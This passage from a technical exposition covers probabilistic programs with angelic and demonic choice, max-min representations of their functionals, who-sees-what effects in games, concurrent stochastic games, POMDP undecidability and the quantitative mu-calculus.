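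Xia also works out the canonical family for Hurwicz's rule. When the rule ranges over all distributions, a set D belongs to the family if, for every distribution p, D contains αp + (1 − α)q for some q. The family contains only the set of all distributions when α = 1, which is pure worst-case reasoning, and every non-empty D when α = 0. More generally, Xia shows that F₁ never exceeds F₂ exactly when the canonical family of F₁ lies inside that of F₂, so a more optimistic rule has a larger canonical family.

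Families of sets restore refinement, which flattening broke. One program guarantees at least as much as another, for every payoff, exactly when its canonical family contains the other's. As before, the effect of the fifth outcome e depends on who can choose it. If the agent may choose e, the family gains the set containing only the distribution that gives e probability 1. If the environment may choose e in response to either pair, both sets in the original two-set family grow, their minima fall, and the canonical family shrinks.

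A mirror-image family puts the minimum outside. Its canonical version consists of the closed convex sets Q whose maximum is never below F, and they are exactly the sets that meet every member of the canonical max-min family. For the four-outcome game, four of them suffice, the segments from a or b to c or d:

G(f) = min( max(f(a), f(c)), max(f(a), f(d)), max(f(b), f(c)), max(f(b), f(d)) ).

Each segment corresponds to one of the environment's four strategies.

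Sometimes a single set is still enough. Xia shows that if swapping the maximum over the family and the minimum over distributions leaves the value unchanged for every payoff, then F is the minimum over the intersection of all the sets. In the four-outcome game the two sets have no distribution in common, so the swap must change the value for some payoff.

### Programs, with and without probability

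McIver and Morgan showed how to construct each of their nested classes of programs from the one below, for both finite and infinite state spaces. The theorem gives this construction explicitly for the finite case. For programs that always terminate, each row of the table lists the condition required in addition to the three properties.

| Choices besides chance | Further condition on F | Representation |
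|---|---|---|
| none | linear | one distribution |
| demonic | superadditive | minimum over one convex set |
| angelic | subadditive | maximum over one convex set |
| both | none | maximum, over a family of convex sets, of the minimum in each |

The last row may look too permissive, since it asks for nothing beyond the three properties. But those are already demanding, as programs that might run forever help to show. The proof still works with the weaker form of constant-additivity that they satisfy, F(f + c) ≤ F(f) + c for c ≥ 0, if the distributions may add up to less than 1. The dual now yields numbers c ≥ 0 and λ ≥ 0 with f + c ≥ λg, so F(f) + c ≥ F(f + c) ≥ λF(g), and λF(g) − c is again a lower bound on F(f). For non-negative payoffs, the weakened condition says the same as

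F( max(f − c, 0) ) ≥ F(f) − c for every c ≥ 0.

So subtracting c from every payoff, with 0 as the floor, costs at most c.

The healthiness conditions in *Theory Transformers* (monotonicity, scaling and feasibility) are weaker. The geometric mean of two non-negative payoffs, √(f(1)·f(2)), satisfies all three, but no program with chance and choice can produce it. Raising each payoff by 0.1, from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1.1), raises the geometric mean from 0 to about 0.33, while it can raise a nesting of averages, minima and maxima by at most 0.1. To rule out such functionals, a verifier has to add the condition on constants.

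McIver and Morgan (1996) studied the space of programs produced by adding angelic choice about twenty years before the minimax theorem of Akian, Gaubert and Hochart. The demonic class came first, and Ying describes its characterisation as combining a topological argument with several lemmas from linear programming, the same tools that prove the finite theorem above.

The hierarchy also has a precursor without probability in the work of Back and von Wright. In their setting, a goal is a set of final states, and a program either guarantees the goal or does not. From a given starting state, a program with both kinds of choice corresponds to a family of sets of final states. The angel picks a set from the family, the demon picks a state from that set, and the program guarantees a goal A exactly when some set in the family lies inside A. Every monotone rule for accepting goals arises in this way,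 since one can take the accepted goals as the family.

Ribeiro (2014), in *Angelic Processes*, uses a version of this model to add angelic choice to CSP, a language for communicating processes. The model is a *multirelation*, which relates a state to sets of states rather than to single states. In the Boolean case, a family is canonical if it contains every superset of its members. This condition is not enough with probability, because the canonical family also includes the coin-flip set M, which contains neither of the two original sets.

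### Payments along the way

If the agent can collect payments before the end, F need not be positively homogeneous. It is still monotone and constant-additive, and those two properties give a formula with a shorter proof:

F(f) = max over all payoffs g of [ F(g) + min over outcomes s of (f(s) − g(s)) ].

Let m be the smallest difference f(s) − g(s). Then f ≥ g + m everywhere, so F(f) ≥ F(g) + m. When g = f, m = 0 and the two sides are equal. Conversely, any F that satisfies the formula is monotone and constant-additive, because raising f never lowers the right-hand side, and adding a constant to f adds the same constant to that side.

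The formula describes a game with no chance in it, even when F itself involves chance. Max names a payoff g, Min names an outcome s, and Max receives f(s) plus a side payment of F(g) − g(s). For example, if F is the expected value under a fair coin and f pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, then F(f) is ½. In the chance-free game, Max names g = (½, −½), for which F(g) is 0. If Min then picks heads, Max receives 1 and pays ½. If Min picks tails, Max receives 0 plus a side payment of ½. Max ends up with ½ either way, because the side bet evens out the two outcomes as averaging did before. The chance-free game is no simpler to solve, because Max needs a continuum of possible side bets to cover every payoff.

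Several mathematicians arrived at these results through Shapley operators, which compute the worths of current states from the worths of next states. A Shapley operator on n states consists of one functional per state, so the theorems apply to each functional separately. According to *Minimax representation of nonexpansive functions and application to zero-sum recursive games*, Kolokoltsov showed in 1992 that every monotone, constant-additive operator on finitely many states is the Shapley operator of some game. He used a minimax formula that Evans had found for Lipschitz functions. Rubinov and Singer (2001) showed that the game need not involve chance, which gives the formula above, and Gunawardena and Sparrow found an equivalent result independently.

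Akian, Gaubert and Hochart added the homogeneous case. They proved that the positively homogeneous operators are exactly those of games that pay nothing until the end, which Everett introduced in 1957 as *recursive games*. Chance cannot be removed from these games, since they have no side payments to replace it. Positively homogeneous operators also describe the limit of an ordinary game as the final payoffs become much larger than the payments along the way. For example, if the value is 0.1 + G(f), then multiplying f by a large k and dividing the value by k gives G(f) + 0.1/k, which tends to G(f) as k grows.

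Some functionals with the three properties need infinitely many sets, and games with simultaneous moves easily produce such functionals. *Ambitropical geometry, hyperconvexity and zero-sum games* notes that Shapley's original game fits the same form if each player's moves are the probabilities with which that player randomises, and Max then has one set for each randomisation. For example, suppose that both players secretly pick one of two options, and Max wins x if both pick the first, 1 if both pick the second, and 0 otherwise. If Max picks the first option with probability q, Max's guaranteed expected payoff is the smaller of qx and 1 − q. The best q is 1/(x + 1), which gives a value of x/(x + 1). This value is a smooth curve in x, whereas a finite family of sets, each with finitely many corners, always gives a piecewise linear value.

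Akian, Gaubert and Hochart show that, for every ε > 0, finitely many sets with finitely many corners are still enough to approximate the result to within ε times the largest absolute payoff. With the maximum outside, leaving sets out can only lower the result, so a verifier who wants a lower bound can safely use the approximation.

### Two selves

Economists reached the theorem by studying *ambiguity*, or uncertainty without known probabilities. In the standard model, the maxmin expected utility of Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), a person judges a prospect by its worst expected utility over one set of distributions, which builds in a dislike of ambiguity. But Xia cites experiments by Heath and Tversky (1991) in which people who felt competent in a subject sought ambiguity out.

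Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004) had kept the other assumptions of the model and dropped that one. The preferences that satisfy the remaining assumptions, which they called invariant biseparable, rank prospects by applying a functional with exactly the three properties to utilities. Xia represents these preferences as a maximum of minima, and so does *Dual-self representations of ambiguity preferences* (Chandrasekher, Frick and colleagues, 2022). Both interpret the formula as a game inside one person, in which an optimistic self chooses a set of distributions and a pessimistic self replies with the worst distribution in it. Chandrasekher and colleagues also give foundations for a way of updating these beliefs on new information, which generalises the older rule of revising every distribution in a set separately.

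Xia also covers the case without homogeneity, where the optimistic self chooses a penalty function c instead of a set, and the pessimistic self minimises p·f + c(p) over all distributions p. Choosing a set is the special case in which the penalty is 0 inside the set and infinite outside.

Experiments cast doubt on one of the theorem's assumptions, constant-additivity, as a description of people. It implies that someone who becomes better off by a fixed amount keeps the same attitude to ambiguity. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, cite experiments by Baillon and Placido in which roughly 40% of subjects behaved this way and another 40% became less averse to ambiguity. They therefore replace p·f with a more general function of p·f and p, and still obtain a maximum of minima. This doesn't affect programs and games that always end, because constant-additivity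 is a theorem there.

### Composition by substitution

A program assigns a functional to each starting state. Write K_s(f) for the worth of starting in s when the payoff at the end is f. As in any backward calculation, the worths computed for a second program serve as the payoff for the first. If F is the functional of the first program from its starting state, the combined program has the functional

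f ↦ F( s ↦ K_s(f) ).

Composition is just substitution. In the four-outcome game, F is the maximum over the two pairs and K_s is the minimum over the outcomes in pair s.

Functional programmers know this pattern as the *continuation monad*. A monad is a way to chain steps whose results are more complicated than a single state. It consists of a trivial step, which does nothing, and a rule for chaining two steps, under which the grouping of a longer chain must not matter. In the continuation monad, a result is any function that takes a payoff f and returns a number. The continuation is the rest of the run, and f gives its value from each state. The trivial step from state s is f ↦ f(s), and chaining is the substitution above. Both ways of grouping three steps produce the same nested expression.

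Most functions of this type do not represent games. For example, f ↦ f(a)² is not homogeneous. But the functionals with the three properties form a self-contained part of the monad, because the trivial step has the properties and chaining preserves them. For constant-additivity, adding c to f adds c to every K_s(f), which in turn adds c to the value of F. The proofs for the other two properties are just as short. Superlinear functionals are also closed under chaining, as are sublinear ones, but a maximum followed by a minimum is generally neither superlinear nor sublinear. Any theory that allows both kinds of choice, in any order, therefore needs the larger class of functionals with the three properties.

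Evaluating a game of several rounds means repeating the substitution. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2015), in *Hypergraph conditions for the solvability of the ergodic equation for zero-sum games*, compute the value of a k-round game with payments in every round by applying the Shapley operator k times, starting from a payoff of 0.

Families of sets also compose, but composing them takes more work. Suppose F and each K_s have their own families. To build one set for the combined program, choose a set C from F's family and, for every middle state s, a set D_s from K_s's family. The new set contains every mixture Σ p(s)q_s with p in C and each q_s in D_s. Each choice of C and the sets D_s is a complete plan for the agent. The maximum over D_s can move outside the minimum over p because the best D_s for one middle state does not depend on how likely that state is.

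The number of sets grows fast when the four-outcome game is repeated, because there is one set for each of the agent's plans and the agent can base each choice on everything that has happened so far. One round needs 2 sets. In two rounds, the agent picks a pair and then plans a second choice for each of the pair's two outcomes, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sets. If k rounds need N sets, then k + 1 rounds need 2N², so three rounds need 128 and four need 32,768. Substitution, by contrast, gives the value of any one payoff over four rounds with 85 evaluations of G, one for each position in which a round can start. The sets are useful for stating and comparing guarantees, and the functionals are useful for calculating them.

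Substitution works only when the second step starts after the first has finished and can depend on its result. If two games run in parallel, their functionals alone do not determine the value of the pair, which also depends on what each player sees of the other game.

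## Who moves first and who sees what

The value of a game can depend heavily on what a player sees before choosing. Suppose one component flips a fair coin and another guesses heads or tails, with a payoff of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. If the guess comes first, the expected payoff is 1/2 whether the guesser is helpful or hostile. If the guesser sees the result before guessing, the payoff is always 1 with a helpful guesser and always 0 with a hostile one.

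| Guesser | Guess before the flip | Guess after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| helpful | max(½, ½) = ½ | ½ max(1, 0) + ½ max(0, 1) = 1 |
| hostile | min(½, ½) = ½ | ½ min(1, 0) + ½ min(0, 1) = 0 |

*A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) uses the same example with an adversary who may also flip its own coins. The adversary can make the probability that the two match anything from 0 to 1 if it moves second, but that probability is always ½ if it moves first.

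Some adversaries move late in the program but still don't know how the coin landed. Researchers on online algorithms (which must answer requests as they arrive) call an adversary *oblivious* if it has to write down all its requests in advance, knowing the algorithm but not its coin flips. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) gives a program logic for this kind of adversary. The adversary fixes a schedule of moves before the program starts, and each adversarial choice uses up the next entry. The guess is right half the time against this adversary, even if it comes after the flip.

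Even when the schedule is fixed in advance, the adversary's choices can depend on a coin flip if one branch uses more entries than the other. Suppose the program makes a dummy adversarial choice only when the coin lands heads, and the adversary then guesses the result. With the schedule "tails, heads", the guess uses the first entry after tails and the second after heads, so it always matches the coin.

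### Which rewriting rules are safe

Chance distributes over both kinds of choice. For any numbers x, y and z and any probability p,

p·x + (1 − p)·min(y, z) = min( p·x + (1 − p)·y, p·x + (1 − p)·z ),

and the same holds with max in place of min. The reason is that scaling both options by 1 − p and adding p·x to each does not change which is smaller. Varacca and Winskel, in *Distributing probability over nondeterminism*, read this law as indifference to whether the environment chooses before or after the probabilistic choice.

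That reading is right only if the environment may choose a plan, meaning a rule for what to do after each result of the flip. In the coin-guessing game, the law turns the late guess into an early choice among four plans: always say heads, always say tails, copy the coin, or say the opposite. A guesser who has to speak before the flip has only the first two.

The other direction fails. Minimum and maximum do not distribute over chance. With x = ½, y = 1, z = 0 and a fair coin,

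min(x, ½y + ½z) = ½, but ½ min(x, y) + ½ min(x, z) = ¼ + 0 = ¼.

On the right-hand side, the demon sees the coin before choosing, so that side can never exceed the left. For an angel, the inequality is reversed.

*Probably Hoare?* (Morgan, McIver and Sanders, 1999) gives two programs that differ in whether a demon chooses before or after a coin flip. In "fair", the demon chooses between setting x to A and flipping a fair coin that sets x to B or C. In "unfair", the coin is flipped first, and the demon then chooses between A and B after one result and between A and C after the other. The two programs guarantee the same probability for every yes-or-no goal about x, and their guarantees can differ only when the payoff takes more than two values. If the payoff is 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, "fair" guarantees an expected payoff of 1 and "unfair" guarantees ½. A later step can make the programs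 differ on a yes-or-no goal too. If that step succeeds with probability ½ from A, 1 from B and 0 from C, the guaranteed probability of success is ½ after "fair" and ¼ after "unfair". A verifier who records only the probabilities of goals about x would treat the two programs as equal, and so get the wrong guarantee for at least one of the longer programs.

Allowing both rewriting rules at once would make all coins that can land both ways equivalent. Let c be a fair coin flip between two outcomes, y and z. A choice between c and c is just c. If choice distributed over chance, c would also equal the program that flips a coin and then offers c or y after heads, and c or z after tails. A chooser can reach y with probability ¾ by taking y after heads and c after tails, or with probability ¼ by taking c after heads and z after tails. The fair coin would then equal an open choice among all coins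 with a bias between ¼ and ¾. Applying the rule again to the two extreme coins widens the range to between 1/16 and 15/16, and further applications extend it to include any coin that can land both ways.

The clash also appears when mathematicians try to combine the two effects as monads, the structures for chaining steps described above. One monad represents open choice with sets of outcomes, and the other represents chance with distributions. A *distributive law*, in Jon Beck's sense, is a uniform rule that turns any distribution over sets into a set of distributions, and having one is enough to combine the two monads. Varacca and Winskel show that no such law exists. Zwart and Marsden present the argument, which they credit to Gordon Plotkin, in *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020).

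Suppose that a rule of this kind turns a fair coin between the sets {a, b} and {c, d} into a set R of distributions. Renaming outcomes before applying the rule must give the same result as renaming them afterwards. If c becomes a and d becomes b, the coin picks between {a, b} and itself, which counts as no coin, so R must become the set of the two certain outcomes a and b. Every distribution in R therefore sits entirely on {a, c} or entirely on {b, d}. Renaming c to b and d to a shows that it also sits entirely on {a, d} or entirely on {b, c}, so it must be a certain outcome. But if b becomes a and d becomes c, the coin picks between {a} and {c}, so R must become the set containing only a fair coin between a and c. Renaming a certain outcome cannot produce a fair coin, so no such rule exists.

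The weak point is the claim that flipping a coin between {a, b} and itself is the same as not flipping it. A chooser who sees the result can take a after heads and b after tails, producing an even mixture of the two. Convex sets already contain these mixtures and do form a monad, which matches choosers who can randomise. *Combining Nondeterminism, Probability, and Termination* (Mio, Sarkis and Vignudelli, 2020) recalls the monad's equations: the usual ones for choice and for chance, plus the law that chance distributes over choice. Varacca and Winskel keep ordinary sets and change the treatment of chance, so that a flip between two identical options differs from no flip. Their version matches choosers who cannot randomise. A third repair, in *Weak Distributive Laws between Monads of Continuous Valuations and of Non-Deterministic Choice* (2024), relaxes Beck's definition of a distributive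 law.

### Components that run side by side

Suppose two components run together, one producing x and the other y, with payoff f(x, y). Let F and K be their functionals. Running the first component first gives F( x ↦ K( y ↦ f(x, y) ) ), and running the second first gives K( y ↦ F( x ↦ f(x, y) ) ). The two agree if both components contain only chance, because the order of summation does not matter. They also agree if both contain only demonic choice, or both only angelic choice. But a coin and a hostile guesser give 0 if the coin is flipped first and ½ if the guesser moves first. So no rule for combining chance with choice can agree with both orders.

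We could treat the two components alike by letting neither see the other, but a calculation that advances both one step at a time gets this case wrong. The CHSH game, which physicists use to test quantum mechanics, has two helpers in separate rooms. A fair coin in each room shows 0 or 1, and each helper sees only the coin in their own room and answers 0 or 1. The helpers win with different answers if both coins show 1, and with matching answers otherwise.

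If the second room runs after the first and its helper sees everything that happened there, the team can always win, and vice versa. If neither helper sees the other's room, let a₀ and a₁ be the first helper's answers to a coin showing 0 or 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second helper's. To win every time they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁, a₁ = b₀ and a₁ ≠ b₁. The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. So they lose in at least one of the four cases, and their best chance of winning is ¾, which they reach by always answering 0. Randomising doesn't help, since it only mixes plans that each win at most ¾ of the time.

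Now suppose an analyst composes the rooms one step at a time, with both flips first and both answers second. After the flips, the state contains both coins, and the usual rule for the second step lets each helper's answer depend on the whole state. The calculation therefore gives 1. To get ¾, the model has to record which parts of the state each chooser has seen.

Modellers of parallel systems therefore have to adopt a convention. In *Mixed Nondeterministic-Probabilistic Automata* (Benveniste and Raclet, 2022), each component has a private random part, a set of visible variables, and a relation between them. Composing two components makes their random parts independent and imposes both relations. Benveniste and Raclet say that the result mostly differs from the parallel composition of Segala's probabilistic automata, an established model of the same kind, and claim that theirs is more useful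 where the two differ. Their running example is a sensor with a one-in-a-million chance of a root failure at each step and a backup that may arrive at any time. Because the model assigns no probabilities to the backup, it does not determine the probability of a missed alarm. They define the "risk" as a pessimistic evaluation of that probability, in which nondeterminism acts as an adversary.

### Matching pennies

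The order of moves also matters between two players, even when nothing is random. In *matching pennies*, Max and Min each put down a penny, heads or tails. Max receives 1 if the pennies match and 0 if they differ. If Min sees Max's penny before choosing, Min plays the opposite and Max gets 0. If Max sees Min's penny first, Max copies it and gets 1.

If both players move at once, both can randomise. This is the earlier simultaneous game, in which Max won x if both picked the first option and 1 if both picked the second, with x = 1. Its value, x/(x + 1), is therefore ½, and each player secures it by playing heads with probability ½. Max loses nothing if Min learns this probability, but must hide the result of the random draw.

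The four-outcome game contains matching pennies. In the original version the environment sees which pair the agent has picked. Suppose instead that the environment only says "first" or "second", so that the agent ends up with the first or second outcome of the chosen pair. For the payoff f = (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6) and for the goal "end in a or d", three arrangements give three different values:

| Who sees what | Value for f | Value for "end in a or d" |
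|---|---|---|
| the environment sees the agent's pair | 0.5 | 0 |
| neither sees the other's move | 4/7 ≈ 0.57 | ½ |
| the agent sees the environment's word | 0.6 | 1 |

In the middle row for f, the agent picks {a, b} with probability 1/7. The agent then gets 1/7 × 1 + 6/7 × 0.5 = 4/7 if the environment says "first", and 1/7 × 0.4 + 6/7 × 0.6 = 4/7 if it says "second". The environment can keep the agent from getting more than 4/7 by saying "first" with probability 2/7. The rules about pairs and payoffs are the same in all three rows, so a model that lists only these rules has no definite max-min value.

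### Von Neumann's theorem

Let M be a payoff matrix with finitely many rows and columns. Max picks a row i, Min picks a column j, and Max receives M(i, j). If Max draws the row from a distribution p and Min independently draws the column from q, the expected payoff is

E(p, q) = Σ p(i) q(j) M(i, j), summed over all i and j.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that

max over p of ( min over q of E(p, q) ) = min over q of ( max over p of E(p, q) ).

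The common number is the value of the matrix game, written val(M) below. When the players can hide their random draws, it no longer matters who announces a strategy first.

The left side can never exceed the right, and the proof takes one line. For any particular p′ and q′,

min over q of E(p′, q) ≤ E(p′, q′) ≤ max over p of E(p, q′).

The left end depends only on p′ and the right end only on q′, so the largest possible left end is at most the smallest possible right end. This proof uses no property of matrices, so moving second never hurts a player in any game where the players' interests are opposed.

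The proof of the reverse inequality does use the matrix. Against a fixed p, some single column is at least as good for Min as any mixture. Max therefore looks for the largest v for which some p gives every column an expected payoff of at least v. Min looks for the smallest w for which some q holds every row to an expected payoff of at most w. These two problems are linear programs and duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal. Games that can go on forever need a further argument, which the next section gives for the games of the mu-calculus (a logic with fixed points).

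### Concurrent games and their one-step operator

A *concurrent stochastic game* puts a matrix game in every state. In state s, Max picks an action i and Min picks an action j at the same time. The pair determines a payment r(s, i, j) and a distribution over next states, in which state t has probability P(t | s, i, j). If v gives the worths of the next states, the worth of s is

T(v)(s) = val of the matrix with entries r(s, i, j) + Σ P(t | s, i, j) · v(t), summed over t.

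T is the Shapley operator of the game. In a turn-based game the matrix has a single column or a single row, so val is just a maximum or a minimum. Raising the entries of a matrix never lowers its value, and adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the value, so T is monotone and constant-additive. If the game has no payments, T is also positively homogeneous. The error bound and the max-min representation from the earlier sections apply to T, though the family of sets may have to be infinite.

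In a well-known example, Max hides behind a hill and wants to get home without being hit by Min, who has one snowball. In each round Max hides or runs while Min throws or waits. If Max runs and Min waits, Max gets home. If Max hides and Min throws, Max also gets home, because the snowball is gone. If Max runs and Min throws, Max loses. If Max hides and Min waits, they play another round. If that next round is worth v, the matrix has entries v and 1 in the row for hiding (against waiting and throwing) and 1 and 0 in the row for running, and its value is 1/(2 − v). Starting from 0 with no rounds left, applying the operator repeatedly gives 1/2 for one round, 2/3 for two and n/(n + 1) for n. In a turn-based version where Min sees Max's move before choosing, the value would be 0 for any number of rounds, because Min would throw exactly when Max runs.

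In *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, He and Parker (2026) build this kind of calculation into the PRISM-games tool, solving one linear program per state in each iteration. Their games also include a hostile "nature" that picks transition probabilities from known intervals. They prove that in their setting nature can commit before or after the players without changing the value, but warn that the order can matter in general.

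### When a player cannot see the state

The step-by-step calculation uses the best choice for each state separately, which is wrong when the player cannot tell two states apart. Suppose a fair coin is flipped under a cup and a helpful player then guesses the side. Each of the two possible states has a correct guess, so the calculation assigns value 1 to both states and therefore to the game. The true value is ½, because the player must make the same guess in both states. The correct calculation takes the maximum over guesses outside the average over coin outcomes, even though the guess comes after the flip.

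With a single player, the method works again if we replace the state with the player's *belief*, the distribution over real states given everything the player has seen. If the player believes the coin shows heads with probability β, the best guess is worth max(β, 1 − β). With no information, β is ½, so the guess is worth ½, as it should be. If the player gets a glimpse that is right 80% of the time, β becomes 0.8 or 0.2, and either way the guess is worth 0.8. An MDP in which the player has such limited information is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It usually has infinitely many possible beliefs, even if it has few real states.

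Beliefs are less useful with two players. Suppose Min peeks under the cup and then makes a visible move. What Max should infer from the move depends on how Min uses what it saw, which the max-min calculation has not yet determined, so no single distribution sums up Max's information.

Even with one player, the exact question has no general algorithm. The extreme case is a player who sees nothing and must commit to a sequence of actions, a model known as a *probabilistic finite automaton*. Azaria Paz showed in 1971 that no algorithm can decide, for every such automaton with finitely many states and rational probabilities, whether some finite sequence of actions reaches the goal with probability above a given threshold. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon (2003) showed that no algorithm can approximate the best probability either. For any fixed ε between 0 and ½, no algorithm can always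 tell whether some sequence succeeds with probability above 1 − ε or every sequence succeeds with probability at most ε, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold. Their proof builds on earlier work by Condon and Richard Lipton, in which the sequence of actions encodes the history of a computing machine and the chance steps test that history for mistakes. Blind players are a special case of POMDPs, which are a special case of games in which Max sees only part of the state, so the results also hold for both.

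The undecidability depends on runs of unlimited length. If the number of steps is fixed, there are only finitely many deterministic plans, and a program can try them all, though this may take very long. If every step has a fixed chance of ending the run, very long runs contribute little, so an algorithm can approximate the value to any accuracy by cutting them off. Even without these limits, an algorithm can still decide whether some strategy in a finite POMDP reaches the goal with probability exactly 1. But Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj proved in 2010 that no algorithm can decide whether a blind player can bring the probability of reaching the goal arbitrarily close to 1.

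### Giving the hostile player full information

A verifier who wants a guarantee for Max can assume that Min sees everything. This is sound because Min can ignore the extra information, so every strategy of a less informed Min is still available. Extra information can therefore lower the least Max can get with a given strategy, but never raise it. A proof that Max gets at least 0.4 against a fully informed Min also holds against a partially informed one.

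Letting Min see the whole state often makes the problem computable. Suppose Max has a fixed strategy that uses only Max's observations and a finite memory. If Min sees the whole state, including that memory, Min faces an ordinary MDP, whose value standard methods can find. If Min is blind, checking the same strategy means solving a POMDP for Min, which makes the problem undecidable again. Finding Max's best strategy stays hard in both cases if Max's view is limited, because giving Min more information does not improve Max's view. Letting Max see everything gives an upper bound on what Max can achieve, but the resulting strategy may be impossible to carry out.

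The bound is sound but can be very loose. Suppose a system draws a random four-digit PIN and an attacker has one try at guessing it. The true chance that the attacker fails is 9,999 in 10,000. But an attacker who sees the whole state can read the PIN, so the guaranteed chance is 0. The model loses any protection that relies on a secret in the same way. To recover it, the verifier must state what the attacker does not see, justify that statement, and find a way to calculate with it.

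"Full information" also needs a definition. The demon of program semantics knows every past flip and choice but no future ones, so a hostile guess before the flip still gives ½. If the demon also knew the future flips, the value would drop to 0, which is still a sound lower bound but a weaker one. In matching pennies, a concurrent game, an opponent who knows the past but not Max's current move holds Max to ½, while one who also sees the current move holds Max to 0.

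## The quantitative mu-calculus and its game

Working backwards through a run requires a last step. A loop may have none, because a state in the loop can lead back to itself, so its value can depend on itself. The equations for these values can have many solutions, and the right one depends on the payoff assigned to an endless run. The quantitative mu-calculus is a notation for these equations that combines averages, minima, maxima and loops, and specifies the intended solution for each loop. Each formula also describes a game between Max and Min.

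### Least and greatest fixed points

Let F be the function that takes a guess at the worth of every state and returns the worths one round earlier. A *fixed point* of F is a guess that F leaves unchanged. The true worths in a loop must be a fixed point, since working out one more round should not change them, but not every fixed point gives the true worths.

The simplest example is a state that leads only to itself. Its equation is x = x, which every number from 0 to 1 solves. If the goal is to reach some other state, the run never gets there and its worth is 0, the least solution. If the goal is to stay in safe states forever and this state is safe, its worth is 1, the greatest solution. The calculus writes μ (mu) for the least fixed point and ν (nu) for the greatest, so reaching a goal is a μ property and staying safe forever is a ν property.

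Iteration shows why this holds in general. If we start with 0 everywhere and apply F n times, we get the probability of reaching the goal within n steps. These values never exceed any fixed point u, because 0 ≤ u and monotonicity give F(0) ≤ F(u) = u, and the same argument applies at each later step. On a finite set of states, their limit, the probability of reaching the goal, is also a fixed point, so it is the least one. For safety, we start with 1 everywhere. After n applications we get the probability of staying safe for n steps, and these values decrease to the greatest fixed point.

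Suppose a machine attempts a task. Each attempt succeeds with probability ¼, breaks the machine with probability ¼ and otherwise leads to another attempt. The probability of success within n attempts is ¼, 3/8, 7/16 and so on, rising to ½. The probability that the machine has not broken after n attempts is ¾, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, falling to ½. The two limits agree because the machine goes on trying forever with probability 0. The choice between μ and ν matters only when endless runs can have positive probability.

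### Who gets the credit for an endless run

With two players, the choice can matter even when endless runs never happen under good play. Suppose that at state s Max may stop with a payoff of 0.3 or go to state t. At t, Min may stop with a payoff of 0.6 or go back to s. The worths satisfy

x_s = max(0.3, x_t) and x_t = min(0.6, x_s).

Both equations give x_s ≥ x_t. If x_s were larger, it would have to be 0.3, and then x_t would also be 0.3, a contradiction. So the two worths are equal, and every common value from 0.3 to 0.6 solves both equations.

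The least fixed point, 0.3, is the value of the game if an endless run has payoff 0. Min would then keep returning to s, so Max does best to stop with 0.3. The greatest fixed point, 0.6, is the value if an endless run has payoff 1. Max would then keep going to t, so Min does best to stop with 0.6. The two games differ only in the payoff for an endless run, and changing it from 0 to 1 doubles the value even though no endless run occurs when both players play optimally.

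Adding a small chance that the game ends at each step gives the equations a single solution, but that solution depends on what such an ending pays. Suppose each move between s and t has a 1% chance of ending the game. If that ending pays 0, s is worth 0.3 and t is worth 0.297. If it pays 1, s is worth 0.604 and t is worth 0.6. The modeller still has to decide who benefits when play goes on for a long time.

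### Syntax and meaning

Kozen's 1983 mu-calculus describes yes-or-no properties. In *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, McIver and Morgan use a version called qMμ, which gives every formula a value between 0 and 1 at each state. The table lists all its constructions, where A is a fixed payoff function, X is a variable that marks where a loop returns, k is a chance step, and G is a yes-or-no condition on states.

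| Formula | Value at state s |
|---|---|
| A | A(s) |
| X | the current guess for X at s |
| {k}φ | the expected value of φ after step k from s, plus the expected payoff if k can end the run |
| φ ⊓ ψ | the smaller of the values of φ and ψ at s |
| φ ⊔ ψ | the larger of the values of φ and ψ at s |
| φ ◁ G ▷ ψ | the value of φ at s if G holds there, otherwise the value of ψ |
| μX·φ | the least fixed point, at s, of the function that takes a guess for X and returns the value of φ |
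| νX·φ | the greatest fixed point of the same function, at s |

For example, μX·(goal ⊔ {k}X) is the probability of reaching the goal by repeating step k, where "goal" is 1 at goal states and 0 elsewhere. The formula νX·(safe ⊓ {k}X) is the probability of staying safe forever. The game on s and t becomes

μX·( (0.3 ⊔ {k}X) ◁ at s ▷ (0.6 ⊓ {k}X) ),

where k moves from s to t and from t to s. Replacing μ by ν changes its value from 0.3 to 0.6.

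A step can also end the run with a payoff. In one of McIver and Morgan's examples, a step leads to state H or state T with probability ¼ each, and with probability ½ ends the run with a payoff of 0.80. The step's value is ¼φ(H) + ¼φ(T) + 0.4.

Every construction is monotone, so raising a guess never lowers the result. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone function on guesses between 0 and 1 has a least and a greatest fixed point. The syntax omits negation because it would break monotonicity. Exchanging ⊓ with ⊔ and μ with ν, and subtracting every payoff from 1, still negates a formula without free variables, changing its value from v to 1 − v. This is the conjugate from earlier, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

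This exchange requires payoffs along the way. If a step ends the game with probability 0.1 and pays nothing, then after the exchange that outcome must pay 1. Ordinary probabilistic programs cannot express this, so McIver and Morgan use small games with payoffs as their basic steps.

### Playing a formula

The game generalises one that Colin Stirling devised for the mu-calculus in which formulas are either true or false. Each position is either a formula paired with a state or a final payoff.

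- At (A, s), the game ends and pays A(s).
- At ({k}φ, s), chance picks the next state s′ and play moves to (φ, s′), unless chance ends the game with a payoff.
- At (φ ⊓ ψ, s), Min picks φ or ψ. At (φ ⊔ ψ, s), Max picks. The state stays the same.
- At (φ ◁ G ▷ ψ, s), play moves to φ if G holds at s and to ψ otherwise.
- At (μX·φ, s) or (νX·φ, s), play enters the loop. A fresh marker, which Stirling calls a *colour*, replaces X in φ, and play continues with φ. Whenever play reaches that colour again, it goes back to φ in the current state.

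In an infinite play, exactly one colour occurs infinitely often. The payoff is 0 if that colour came from a μ and 1 if it came from a ν.

Colours are needed when one loop lies inside another. Let B be a set of states, and compare two formulas with the same body:

νX·μY·( {k}X ◁ B ▷ {k}Y ) and μY·νX·( {k}X ◁ B ▷ {k}Y ).

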